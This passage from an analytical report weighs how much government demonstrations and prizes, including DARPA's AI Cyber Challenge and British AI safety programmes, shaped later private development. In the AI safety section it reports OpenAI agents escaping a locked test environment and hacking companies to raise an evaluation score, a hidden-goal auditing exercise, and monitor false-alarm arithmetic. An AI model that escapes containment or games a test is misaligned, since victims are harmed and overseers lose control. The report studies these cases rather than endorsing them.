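A repair can stop a crash without removing the flaw that caused it. Some agents, for example, stopped an infinite loop by limiting the number of iterations, which left the original mistake in place. Other repairs introduced new errors, such as one to an image library that stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

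Automatic tests often miss faulty repairs. Two general agents produced repairs that passed every automatic check, but experts who read them for Zhang and colleagues judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. The contest's two highest-scoring teams had lower error rates, 16% and 21%, partly because they tested each repair against several crashes.

Even the lower rate is a problem for maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project. If a system sends a maintainer 50 repairs and 16% are wrong, the maintainer has to read all 50 to find the eight bad ones. The contest's penalties gave teams a reason to send fewer bad repairs, but a person still has to spend time checking the repairs they send.

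### What happened to the released systems

Four teams published their systems on the day of the results, and DARPA said the rest would follow within weeks. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their technology into important software. That was about 6% of the $22.5 million they had awarded in the semifinal and final.

The code was free but expensive and awkward to run. The systems ran on clusters of cloud computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per program, whereas many maintainers need something that runs cheaply on one machine. Zhang and colleagues treat adoption mainly as unfinished work. They recommend that a future contest include a track with tight computing limits and involve maintainers in the design from the start.

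Researchers have made more visible use of the results. Georgia Tech's OSS-CRS project provides a common platform for running and combining parts of systems that find and repair flaws. Researchers also use software flaws from the contest as a shared test. *Prism* (2026), a paper on a newer repair system, reports that the system fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest.

The clearest commercial follow-up involves Trail of Bits, a New York security firm that existed before the contest. In June 2026 it started Patch the Planet with OpenAI. Its engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws in open-source projects, check the results themselves and help maintainers fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers proposed 64 changes to 19 projects in the first week, and that maintainers had already accepted 37.

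The firm describes using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model and Codex coding agent rather than Buttercup, the system that won it second place in the contest. The contest probably gave the firm's engineers useful practice, and the new programme also delivers repairs along with reports. But the firm already did this kind of work professionally, so the fact that the partnership followed the contest is weak evidence that the contest led to it.

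### How general models caught up

In February 2026, members of the winning team tested ten combinations of coding agents and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the contest's 63 planted flaws. They used the agents as sold, with no special instructions. Each agent received the program, an input that crashed it and a record of the crash, and had three attempts at a repair. The testers then reviewed all 630 repairs by hand.

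Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best agents correctly repaired about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36. In the earlier laboratory test, Claude Code had correctly repaired 33 of the same flaws under the same conditions. About 20% of the best agents' apparently successful repairs were wrong, close to the rate for the top contest systems. The results improved slightly when another AI model chose between three agents' repairs.

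One commercial agent could thus repair about as many planted flaws as all seven contest systems together. The comparison favors the agent, because the contest systems had to find each flaw first, handle dozens of programs at once and keep running for six days. But the testers had built the winning system, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its replacements' performance.

General models also became much better at finding flaws. Trail of Bits reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a complete fuzzing laboratory for a much-reviewed program in less than a day, a job the firm estimates would have taken one of its specialists two to three weeks. Its engineers concluded that finding flaws was "now the easy part", and that the effort had shifted to confirming them, judging their severity and writing repairs that maintainers would accept.

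However, the contest systems combined language models with other software, some of which is still useful. The internet company Cloudflare argues that a coding agent follows one idea at a time and loses information when it works through a large program. A security audit needs hundreds of separate investigations, with software that stores the results and removes duplicates. The seven finalists had to build this kind of software, though Cloudflare's argument doesn't show that it got the idea from them.

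### How much the contest changed private development

DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said the contest had turned sceptics about AI into "advocates and adopters", though he had a stake in saying so. AI companies also had strong reasons to improve their models' ability to program regardless of DARPA, since they sell coding tools to businesses.

In Team Atlanta's test, changing the model affected the results more than changing the software around it. The AI companies supplied the models, while the contestants mostly built the surrounding software. This suggests that most of the later improvement came from the companies' general training rather than from designs the contest produced.

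The test does not settle whether the contest affected later private development, because companies may have learned from the contest in ways the test could not detect. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams technical support and could have seen where their own models failed. They could also study the published systems. But no public record ties any model's training to the contest.

There is moderate evidence that the contest helped security research, since other researchers have reused software flaws and code from it, but only weak evidence that it changed what the AI companies built. Competitors in the driverless-vehicle races, by contrast, went on to staff Google's project when few firms were investing. When DARPA held the AI contest, private companies were already spending heavily in the field, and their products overtook the prize-winning systems within months.

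### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server without a password. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far.

Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) reports that researchers had found several related bugs in PHP in 2024, but developers did not fix them because nobody knew how to exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to show that an attack was possible. This took two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. OpenAI credits its model with finding one of the two flaws, while EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research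 Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) cites experts who stressed the role of human guidance.

Calif was not a finalist in the contest, and PHP was not one of its 24 projects. The discovery is therefore better evidence of what general models could do by late 2026 than of the contest's influence. It also shows how much repair work the contest had left out.

| | AI Cyber Challenge | PHP flaws |
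|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a repair | 45 minutes on average | About ten weeks |
| Size of the repair | Just over 300 lines for one of the larger ones | More than 10,000 lines in about 200 files |
| Who had to approve it | The organisers' tests and scoring | A small group of volunteers and contractors |

The PHP figures come from *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). Writing the code accounted for only part of the delay. *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, said a shortage of specialists and the habit of deciding by consensus had slowed work on one flaw for months. A week before the release, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) had explained that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict, so faster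 discovery by AI adds to the team's workload.

News of the flaws leaked before the repairs were ready for release. Identification numbers for the flaws appeared on internet forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its demonstration. The software company Chainguard then released repaired copies before the agreed time. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early release, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

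Whittaker judged at the end of October that website owners had largely escaped a wave of mass attacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The good outcome does not settle that question, because the rush to install the repairs may have prevented the attacks. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's developers repaired seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which remained because an October repair was incomplete.

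### Whether defenders gained more than attackers

Anyone can download the contest's systems, including criminals and hostile governments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt them to attack software or misuse the contest's data on real flaws. To reduce the risk, they left details of the real flaws out of their paper, and the organisers reported those flaws privately to maintainers. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the systems help defenders more than attackers because they repair flaws as well as find them.

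That argument is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can ignore the repair software. Attackers also need fewer steps. A defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, have it checked, release it and persuade millions of users to install it. Publishing the repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attempted attacks on PHP servers increased soon after the October release, and that many servers were running outdated versions.

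Defenders, unlike attackers, can examine new code before anyone uses it. The contest rewarded this by hiding almost half of the planted flaws in recent changes. Language models also helped most with these changes, which contained 15 of the 22 flaws that the systems found and laboratory fuzzing missed. A project that checked every change could remove some flaws before the code was released. These checks would not remove flaws in code already in use, such as the PHP bugs, which had been there for more than a decade.

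The released systems themselves have probably not given attackers or defenders much of an advantage, because they are costly to run and general models now offer both sides much of the same ability. Any advantage more likely went to defenders, who received repairs for a dozen real flaws from the final alone. The evidence for this is weak, because no one has published a count of the attacks or repairs that later users have made with the systems.

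OpenAI and Anthropic have handled the same risk differently by first giving their strongest security models only to selected researchers, as Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* describes. This gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but it also means the companies decide who counts as a defender. With its open release, DARPA avoided making that decision but gave defenders no head start.

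OpenAI expects the head start to be short. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes assigning more than 250 people to find and fix flaws in the company's own systems with its latest models. OpenAI sells such models and benefits if customers share its urgency, but the PHP case supports its concern about time. Few open-source projects could assign that many people. Trail of Bits found that written guidance on what a project considers a serious flaw greatly reduced false alarms, and providing it is one of the easier ways to help a small team keep up.

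## How the cases compare, and what larger samples show

The six cases cover eight programmes, because Congress had ordered fusion machines and a nuclear prototype long before the current programmes in those fields began.

| Programme | Who chose it | Test | Who paid | Who judged | Date met? | What firms did next | Evidence that it influenced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated highway, 1997 | Congress | Operate an automated road or test track | Mostly the federal government | The consortium, then outside reviewers | Yes | Continued with driver aids | Weak |
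| Driverless races, 2004–2007 | DARPA | Finish a course without human help | DARPA, teams and sponsors | DARPA | Not in 2004 | Google hired competitors, and others founded companies | Moderate that the industry started sooner |
| Cargo flights, 2006–2013 | NASA | Deliver cargo to the space station | NASA, and the companies slightly more | NASA | No | SpaceX sold launches to other customers | Moderate that a competitive rocket arrived sooner |
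| Fusion law of 1980 | Congress | Operate a test device by 1990 | Congress, far less than planned | Nobody | No | Had no demonstration to respond to | None |
| Fusion milestones, since 2020 | Congress and the Department of Energy | Meet targets agreed with each company | Almost entirely private investors | The department's expert reviewers | No, the first phase overran | Raised billions, much of it beforehand | Weak |
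| Nuclear prototype law of 2005 | Congress | Produce electricity or hydrogen by 2021 | The partners never agreed | Nobody | No | At least one used the fuel the project had studied | Weak |
| Test reactors, 2025–2026 | The president | Bring three reactors to criticality | The companies | The Department of Energy | Yes | Aalo began a second reactor | Moderate that tests came sooner, weak for investment |
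| AI software repair, 2023–2025 | DARPA and ARPA-H | Find and repair planted flaws | DARPA, ARPA-H and AI companies | The organisers | Yes | General coding agents caught up | Weak for products |

Whether a programme met its date did not predict its later influence. The automated highway, the test reactors and the AI contest were all on time, but there is only weak evidence that they changed what firms later sold. The evidence of bringing an industry forward is strongest for DARPA's programme, whose first race nobody finished, and NASA's, whose two successful companies were more than two and a half years late. One likely reason is that a sponsor can be confident of meeting a date only if the test is easy or loosely worded, and firms learn little from an easy test. The comparison is unfair to the newer programmes, which have had less time to influence firms. The reactors, for example, ran their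 tests only in June and July 2026.

Congress set deadlines for three of the programmes. Only the automated highway programme, which had the loosest test, met its deadline. DARPA and NASA designed their own programmes and already had money for them, which may explain why both reached a real test. But DARPA also designed the AI contest, so leaving the choice to an agency does not guarantee much influence on private firms.

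### Two broad samples of demonstrations

In 1976 Baer and colleagues examined 24 federal demonstrations for RAND. Their case studies, published alongside the main report, cover 15 of them, including a dial-a-ride bus service, a plant that made protein concentrate from fish, and a hydraulic artificial knee. In the successful projects, the technology usually worked before the demonstration began. Local participants shared the cost and risk, and somebody outside the federal government had proposed the project. An industry already existed that could sell the product, and its intended users had helped plan the demonstration.

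Baer and colleagues concluded that a technology spreads mainly because customers want it ("market pull") and much less because its developers promote it. They found that large projects with heavy federal funding were especially likely to run into difficulty.

The sample is too small to show which of these traits mattered. The study lists six, including the absence of a tight deadline. If each is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, far more than the 24 projects. The traits also tend to occur together, because a company is more willing to share the cost of a technology that already works and has customers.

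In *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support*, Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus (2018) assembled a much larger sample of 511 projects in nine areas, including nuclear power, wind power, steel, cement and synthetic fuels. They recorded each project's timing, purpose, size and share of public funding.

Nemet (2023), in *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations*, reports that the share of project costs paid by private companies appeared to fall over time, though the trend was not statistically significant. If demonstrations steadily made investors more confident, that share might be expected to rise. But later projects may also have been larger and riskier, so the apparent fall is not good evidence that demonstrations fail to reassure investors.

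Nemet's main practical recommendation is that governments fund a series of increasingly large projects, so that engineers can correct mistakes before they become expensive. He also warns against projects that make sense only if fuel prices keep rising, because they may be cancelled if prices fall. Actual prices vary widely, although economic theory predicts a continued rise for a fuel that will run out.

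All 511 projects are demonstrations, so the sample has no comparison group of similar technologies that were not demonstrated. It can help a government decide how to run a demonstration, but not estimate how much private development demonstrations cause.

### Carbon capture plants that companies mostly did not build

Carbon capture equipment separates carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust. The operator then stores the gas underground, often in an oil field, where it helps push out more oil. GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021) examines 11 large demonstrations that the Department of Energy selected under programmes it began in 2009. Companies built three of them.

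| | Coal projects | Industrial projects |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 8 | 3 |
| Built | 1 | 2 |
| Federal spending | $684 million | $438 million |
| Average planned budget | More than $1.4 billion | About $360 million |
| How the department chose | Committed to each project at its first selection | Paid for early work on 13 projects, then chose three |

The department spent $472 million on four coal projects and ended its agreements with all four before construction began. The $472 million was 42% of its spending on the whole group. The only completed coal project, Petra Nova in Texas, began operating in late 2016 and stopped in May 2020 because oil prices were low. Both completed industrial plants were still running in October 2021.

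Officials and companies told GAO that the technical problems could be solved and that most of the projects failed for economic reasons. Natural gas became cheaper, which made electricity from coal less competitive. Companies had also expected Congress to create a market that would reward them for capturing carbon, but it did not. The industrial plants were less exposed because they did not sell electricity.

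Size was another obstacle. Companies completed none of the five projects with budgets above $500 million. Nemet quotes a follow-up study of carbon capture that found each extra million tonnes of annual capacity raised the risk of failure by nearly 50%.

The department made the coal projects riskier by hurrying. Negotiating an agreement of this kind normally takes up to a year, but the department allowed less than three months because it wanted to start spending money from the 2009 economic stimulus. Southern Company withdrew, saying it could not plan a nearly $700 million investment in that time. For the industrial projects, the department waited for more design work before committing most of its money. This was probably a better method, but the industrial projects were also smaller and had better markets, so their higher completion rate does not show how much the method helped.

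The department had not fully corrected these practices several years later. GAO's *Decarbonization* (2024) found that the office handling most of the department's carbon capture research funding did not always follow guidance on reducing risk.

### Why governments keep paying for failing projects

Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied federal projects of the 1970s and early 1980s in *The Technology Pork Barrel*. ITIF's *More and Better* (2020) describes their argument that politics distorts a large demonstration from start to finish. Politicians favour projects that bring jobs to particular places, even when the technology is a poor choice. Companies have reason to give low cost estimates at first and raise them once the government has committed. By the time a project is clearly failing, it has workers and suppliers who want it to continue.

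Suppose finishing a failing plant would cost $435 million and produce nothing useful. If the 435 congressional districts split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million. If a fifth of the money went to local workers and suppliers, the host district would receive $87 million. Its representative would have a strong reason to defend the plant, and the other 434 would each have only a weak reason to oppose it.

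Hart compared this argument with the record of 53 energy projects that the Obama administration began between 2009 and 2011. He found that the Department of Energy had become better at ending projects that were performing badly. He gives some of the credit to the stimulus law, which provided the money upfront and gave the department a deadline for spending it. Projects therefore did not need a new vote every year, but they could not continue indefinitely.

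GAO's evidence, which covers some of the same projects, reflects less well on the department. Senior officials told staff to keep supporting coal projects that had missed important milestones. As a result, the department spent almost $300 million more than it had planned on the early stages of the four projects it later ended. Department documents indicate that it might have kept funding some of them if Congress had extended the law's deadline. That deadline therefore seems to explain much of what Hart credits to better management.

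The largest of Hart's projects, a coal plant called FutureGen, fits Cohen and Noll's argument well. The Bush administration withdrew its support in 2008 as cost estimates rose. The plant was to be built in President Obama's home state. He had promised during his campaign to revive it, and his administration did so in 2009 with a more modest design. According to GAO, the Department of Energy chose the new version without a competition, on the secretary's instructions. The department ended the project in 2015, before construction, when the stimulus money was about to expire.

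The stimulus deadline thus encouraged the department to choose coal projects too quickly and later forced it to stop paying for them. Baer and colleagues warned against tight schedules for the technical work. A cutoff date for public money may still be useful if the agency has enough time to choose projects well.

Dividing a project into stages does not by itself prevent waste. NASA and the Department of Energy both set milestones that allowed them to stop paying. NASA used this power to drop Rocketplane Kistler, but the Department of Energy's leaders overrode their own limits.

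Cohen and Noll's argument explains less about the fusion law of 1980 and the nuclear prototype law of 2005. The projects under both laws were underfunded, even though Congress had already promised the nuclear prototype to Idaho.

### Farm machinery prizes and a test of cause

In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) found a way to reduce the bias that arises when sponsors offer prizes for technologies that are already improving. They studied contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. The society announced most prizes a year ahead and tested the machines, often on working farms. From 1856 to 1872 it rotated the prizes among three groups of machines: those for preparing and draining land, growing and harvesting crops, and processing crops and animal feed.

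The rotation gave each group a turn every three years, whether or not inventors were already interested in it. Brunt and colleagues could therefore compare patents for the same kind of machine in years with and without prizes. They also counted the patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, since an owner would be unlikely to pay that much to keep a worthless patent.

| Change in the prizes offered | Estimated effect, 1856–1872 |
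|---|---|
| One more medal of any kind | 8% more patents and 18% more renewed patents |
| One more gold medal | 144% more entries, 12–16% more patents and 23% more renewed patents |
| Twice as much prize money | Less than 1% more patents |

The estimates for entries and renewed patents weakened in some tests that also accounted for prize money. Over the full century, Brunt and colleagues found that prizes attracted more entries but had no statistically significant effect on patents. The rotation years still provide the best evidence, because the society could not choose whichever machines were in fashion.

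The researchers found no significant sign that inventors switched from one kind of machine to another to compete for the prizes, which could have displaced other useful work. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the contests, perhaps because they learned from the prize list what farmers needed. The researchers could not rule out that some inventors delayed their patents until a prize year, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

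Medals may have worked better than money because they helped inventors sell machines. The average cash prize was only about a third of the price of one winning machine, but a winner could advertise the society's approval. The judges protected the value of that approval by refusing to give prizes to inadequate machines. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves of grain and awarded it the next year to an improved model.

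The Royal Society of Arts had a much less successful programme. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, matched several thousand of the prizes it gave between 1750 and 1850 with patent records. The society did not give prizes for patented inventions, so inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually chose a patent instead, which left the society with the less valuable ones. Fields in which it gave more prizes later produced fewer important discoveries. The society eventually abandoned prizes for inventions and campaigned for a stronger patent system.

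Brunt and Khan probably reach different conclusions largely because the two societies had different patent rules. The agricultural society let inventors enter patented machines in its contests and keep their patent rights. The two societies' contests also took place mostly in different periods and covered different products, so the patent rules may not be the whole explanation. Still, the fusion milestone programme had a similar problem when companies left valuable research out of their milestones to protect future patents.

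### Whether a government award attracts investors

ARPA-E, a US government energy research agency modelled on DARPA, funds research that is often too risky for private investors. Although it does not mainly stage demonstrations, its awards help show whether a government's technical approval attracts private money, as supporters of the fusion programme believe.

In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues compared 25 young companies that received awards in 2010 with other clean-energy start-ups, taking account of each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier investment. The 25 later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms, but they had no clear advantage in raising venture capital, surviving, being bought or going public.

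ITIF (2017) reported that companies funded by ARPA-E raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups. In the later study by Goldstein and colleagues, 52% of the ARPA-E companies raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40% of other start-ups. But ARPA-E had tended to choose companies that already had investors. After the researchers adjusted for this, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. With only 25 companies, they could not rule out a large benefit or a modest harm.

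The companies with awards raised more than applicants that ARPA-E had encouraged but then rejected. Start-ups that had never applied also raised more than the rejected applicants, so this comparison probably overstates the awards' effect. An evaluation that compares the fusion programme's winners with its rejected applicants should therefore also include companies that did not apply.

### Four explanations for success

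The first possible explanation is that the technology was ready. Baer and colleagues found that it was in successful projects, and the fusion law of 1980 shows what can happen when it isn't. The main evidence against this explanation is DARPA's races, which probably helped to start an industry even though the technology was far from ready when DARPA planned them. The carbon capture projects also count against it, since companies abandoned most of them despite having solutions to the technical problems.

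Readiness probably matters most when a sponsor can afford only one attempt. DARPA could afford a second desert race after the first one failed, but a government that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a power plant cannot easily try again.

An objective test is another plausible explanation. The agricultural society's engineers measured how much force a horse needed to pull a plough, and DARPA measured how far each vehicle travelled. Congress set no such standard for the automated highway, so the demonstration settled few technical questions. The test reactors are the counterexample, because criticality at zero power was an objective test but customers learned little from it. An objective test helps only if its result could change somebody's decision to buy or invest.

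The automated highway also supports the case for an independent judge, because the consortium both promoted the technology and assessed it. But NASA was far from independent, since it chose the cargo companies, gave them technical help, approved their milestones and needed their flights to succeed. This did little harm to the final test because anyone could see whether a capsule had reached the space station.

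The Royal Society of Arts did not let a professional chemist chair its chemistry committee. This reduced conflicts of interest, but it also meant that the chairman might not know the subject well. Risking a less expert judge for the sake of independence is worthwhile mainly when the judge has to interpret the evidence, as with a reactor design or a study of legal obstacles.

A waiting buyer has the broadest support of the four explanations. It fits RAND's finding about market pull, the failure of the coal projects and the importance of NASA's cargo contracts. The driverless races count against it, because the Army never bought the fleet that Congress wanted and nobody was yet waiting to run driverless taxis. Google could pay for years of development without a customer, so a patient investor can sometimes take a buyer's place.

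Petra Nova shows that one outlet may not be enough. Its carbon dioxide went to an oil field, and the plant stopped when oil became cheap. The evidence that buyers matter is also partly circular, because a technology that was already promising is more likely to have customers waiting for it.

An innovation may also spread more easily when a single organisation can adopt it, as the 1978 review for the Office of Technology Assessment proposed. Automated highways needed carmakers, road agencies and voters to agree, whereas Google could start its driverless-car project alone. The explanation fits these two cases. The nuclear prototype also needed several partners, but it had too many other problems to be a fair test.

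### The bias in famous successes

Studying only well-known successes can make an ordinary feature look like a cause. Suppose that governments run 100 demonstrations, 80 with an objective test and 20 without, and that a tenth of each group leads to a new industry:

With an objective test: 8 successes out of 80, or 10%

Without one: 2 successes out of 20, or 10%

The test makes no difference in this example. But a writer who looked only at the ten successes, eight of which had an objective test, might conclude that the test caused them. The writer would have to count the failures too to notice the mistake.

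Advocates of prizes often cite the reward that Britain offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Khan complains that such cases influence policy without much examination, and notes that this one inspired a new £10 million prize for work on drug-resistant infections. Historians of prizes disagree about whether Britain paid the original reward. Khan says it never did, while Brunt and colleagues say that the clockmaker John Harrison received part of the money in 1773 after a bitter dispute.

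DARPA's driverless races are much better known than its Launch Challenge, which ended without awarding its main prize. Someone who studied only the races would overestimate what a DARPA contest usually achieves.

Famous failures can make demonstrations seem less useful than they are. ITIF argues that expensive failures have repeatedly made politicians reluctant to fund demonstrations, and presents shale gas as an important exception. The Department of Energy demonstrated large-scale hydraulic fracturing in 1977 and, with a private partner, a more advanced version in a horizontal well in 1986. By 2020 shale supplied 70% of American gas. Tax credits and other federal help contributed to this growth along with the demonstrations.

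Someone who judged the shale demonstrations after five or ten years might have called them a failure. Hart writes of his own sample, in ITIF's *U.S. May Need New Agency to Bridge Gap Between Clean Energy R&D*, that a successful energy demonstration may take decades to have its full effect. Shale gas later made gas cheaper, which helped cause the coal projects in GAO's review to fail, so one federal demonstration programme probably harmed another.

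A fairer sample includes every project a programme selected, whatever happened to it afterwards. GAO's carbon capture sample does this, so it includes the eight plants that were never built. The agricultural society's records are more useful still, because they list losing entries as well as winners.

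## Public demonstration programmes for safer AI

Britain plans to test AI safety tools in two programmes by paying people to attack them, but neither programme had published a result by December 2026. It also funds research on controlling AI systems, but that research does not include a public test. In the United States, an executive order set a date in August 2026 for demonstrating an AI research platform, but the demonstration concerned scientific work, not safety. The other main American measures are policy recommendations and bills.

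### Which capabilities matter for safety

A safety-relevant AI capability is anything an AI system or tool can do to help people prevent, detect or limit harm from AI or its misuse. One example is repairing software flaws, the task in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Current programmes and proposals cover four others.

**Explaining a model's internal workings.** A language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, and its developers cannot read its reasons directly from them. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers do. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. A public contest could work the same way, because the organisers would know the right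 answer in advance.

**Proving properties of software.** A mathematical proof covers every input to a program, not just the ones tested, provided its assumptions hold. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took engineers about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026). AI can search for proofs much faster, and a small checking program can confirm each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 tasks, language models wrote code and a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another, though models have improved since.

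**Detecting misbehaviour.** On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads what agents do and raises an alarm. Suppose that agents take a million actions, ten of them dangerous, and that a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

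Real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Reporting only the 90% figure from a demonstration would make this monitor look much more useful than it is.

**Verifying how computing power is used.** Governments may want to know where advanced chips are and what they are computing. To check a chip's location, a server can send it a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, then:

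Greatest distance by fibre = 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres

A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot send it faster than light. The method fails if someone copies the secret key to a computer in an approved country.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public agency that funds high-risk research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA wants to demonstrate that large groups of AI agents can produce software and control systems with mathematical guarantees of safety.

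The original plan was more ambitious. ARIA intended to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would block any AI action not proven to stay within agreed limits on risk. ARIA hoped to demonstrate gatekeepers on tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, and so persuade governments and companies to require them for all powerful AI.

ARIA has since changed course for two reasons, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan. AI improved faster than the agency had expected, so it moved £18 million from training specialised models to building open-source tools that any model can use. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled the next round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it thought the need was most urgent. It let projects from the first round finish. One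 first-round team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

The decision about specialised models looks sensible given that general coding agents matched the AI Cyber Challenge's prize-winning systems within months. But the change reduced what the programme could show about AI safety. A gatekeeper would have restricted what an AI system could do. The new projects use AI to make other software safer, which would limit the damage from a hostile or misused AI without making the AI itself more trustworthy.

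In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for the cybersecurity work. It plans to fund three to six "blue teams", with roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build secure software and prove that it has certain properties. A separate "red team", with £2 million to £3 million, will try to break what they build. The work runs in eight-week cycles:

| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Each blue team states what its software must never do and which attacks it must resist, then builds the software and the proof |
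| 7 | The red team, which has watched the work throughout, attacks the software and reports every attempt |
| 8 | The blue team studies the report and agrees a new, usually harder, target with ARIA |

One suggested target is SSH, the software that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The attacker may send any data to the server but has no password. The blue team would have to prove that no such data could crash the program or let the attacker in. ARIA describes a complete replacement for existing SSH servers as the most ambitious version of this project.

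A proof can show that software meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do, but the specification may be incomplete. The red team looks for what it omits. ARIA excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people or tampering with suppliers, and cites estimates that purely technical attacks, the kind such proofs address, account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

ARIA has avoided some weaknesses of earlier programmes. No organisation may serve on both sides, whereas the automated-highway consortium had to both promote and assess its own technology. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check them, whereas outsiders could not check most of the fusion milestones. Teams keep ownership of their software, but ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require an open release if a team has not moved towards using it within 12 months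 of finishing. ARIA refuses to negotiate its funding terms, which should avoid the year of talks that the fusion companies went through but may put off some applicants.

Surviving the red team's week of attacks is a useful but not conclusive test of software, because a criminal can spend months on a valuable target. ARIA will also judge whether a product is practical and likely to be adopted. This should discourage teams from proving things about software that nobody wants, but these judgements are less objective than testing whether the red team can break in.

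Safeguarded AI is a public demonstration programme because ARIA pays for the tests and plans a final showcase, but no law requires the demonstrations. In May, ARIA intended to choose teams by the end of July and start work on 1 September. In December, it was still promising to announce the winners "in the coming months". Starting in January instead of on 1 September would reduce the number of cycles a team has time for before the programme ends in November 2027 from about eight to five.

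### A marketplace run by AI agents

ARIA's other programme with a public test, Scaling Trust, is more like DARPA's races. It has nearly £50 million to study how AI agents can deal safely with one another on people's behalf. Its main event will be the Arena, a physical site in Britain where agents will run small businesses that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* promises several million pounds in prizes for the best teams. Other teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses.

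The organisers want to score agents on both task performance and security. Both matter because an agent that refuses every offer is hard to cheat but useless, while one that accepts every offer may do well until somebody exploits it. Teams will have reason to neglect security if the prizes reward only profit, so the weighting of the two scores is important. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to do so in early 2027.

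The British government announced more money for contests in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists a £25 million challenge fund for companies working on AI and cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) also lists a £15 million AI challenge prize. These announcements set budgets, but the contests' value as demonstrations will depend on which tests officials choose.

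### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, started the Alignment Project in July 2025. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The project funds work on how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and on how to design systems that do not try.

More than 800 teams applied to the first round of AISI's alignment research fund. AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also funders.

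One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A Stanford team is studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict. It plans to test whether the method still works on larger models and whether the added predictability helps steer training towards safer results.

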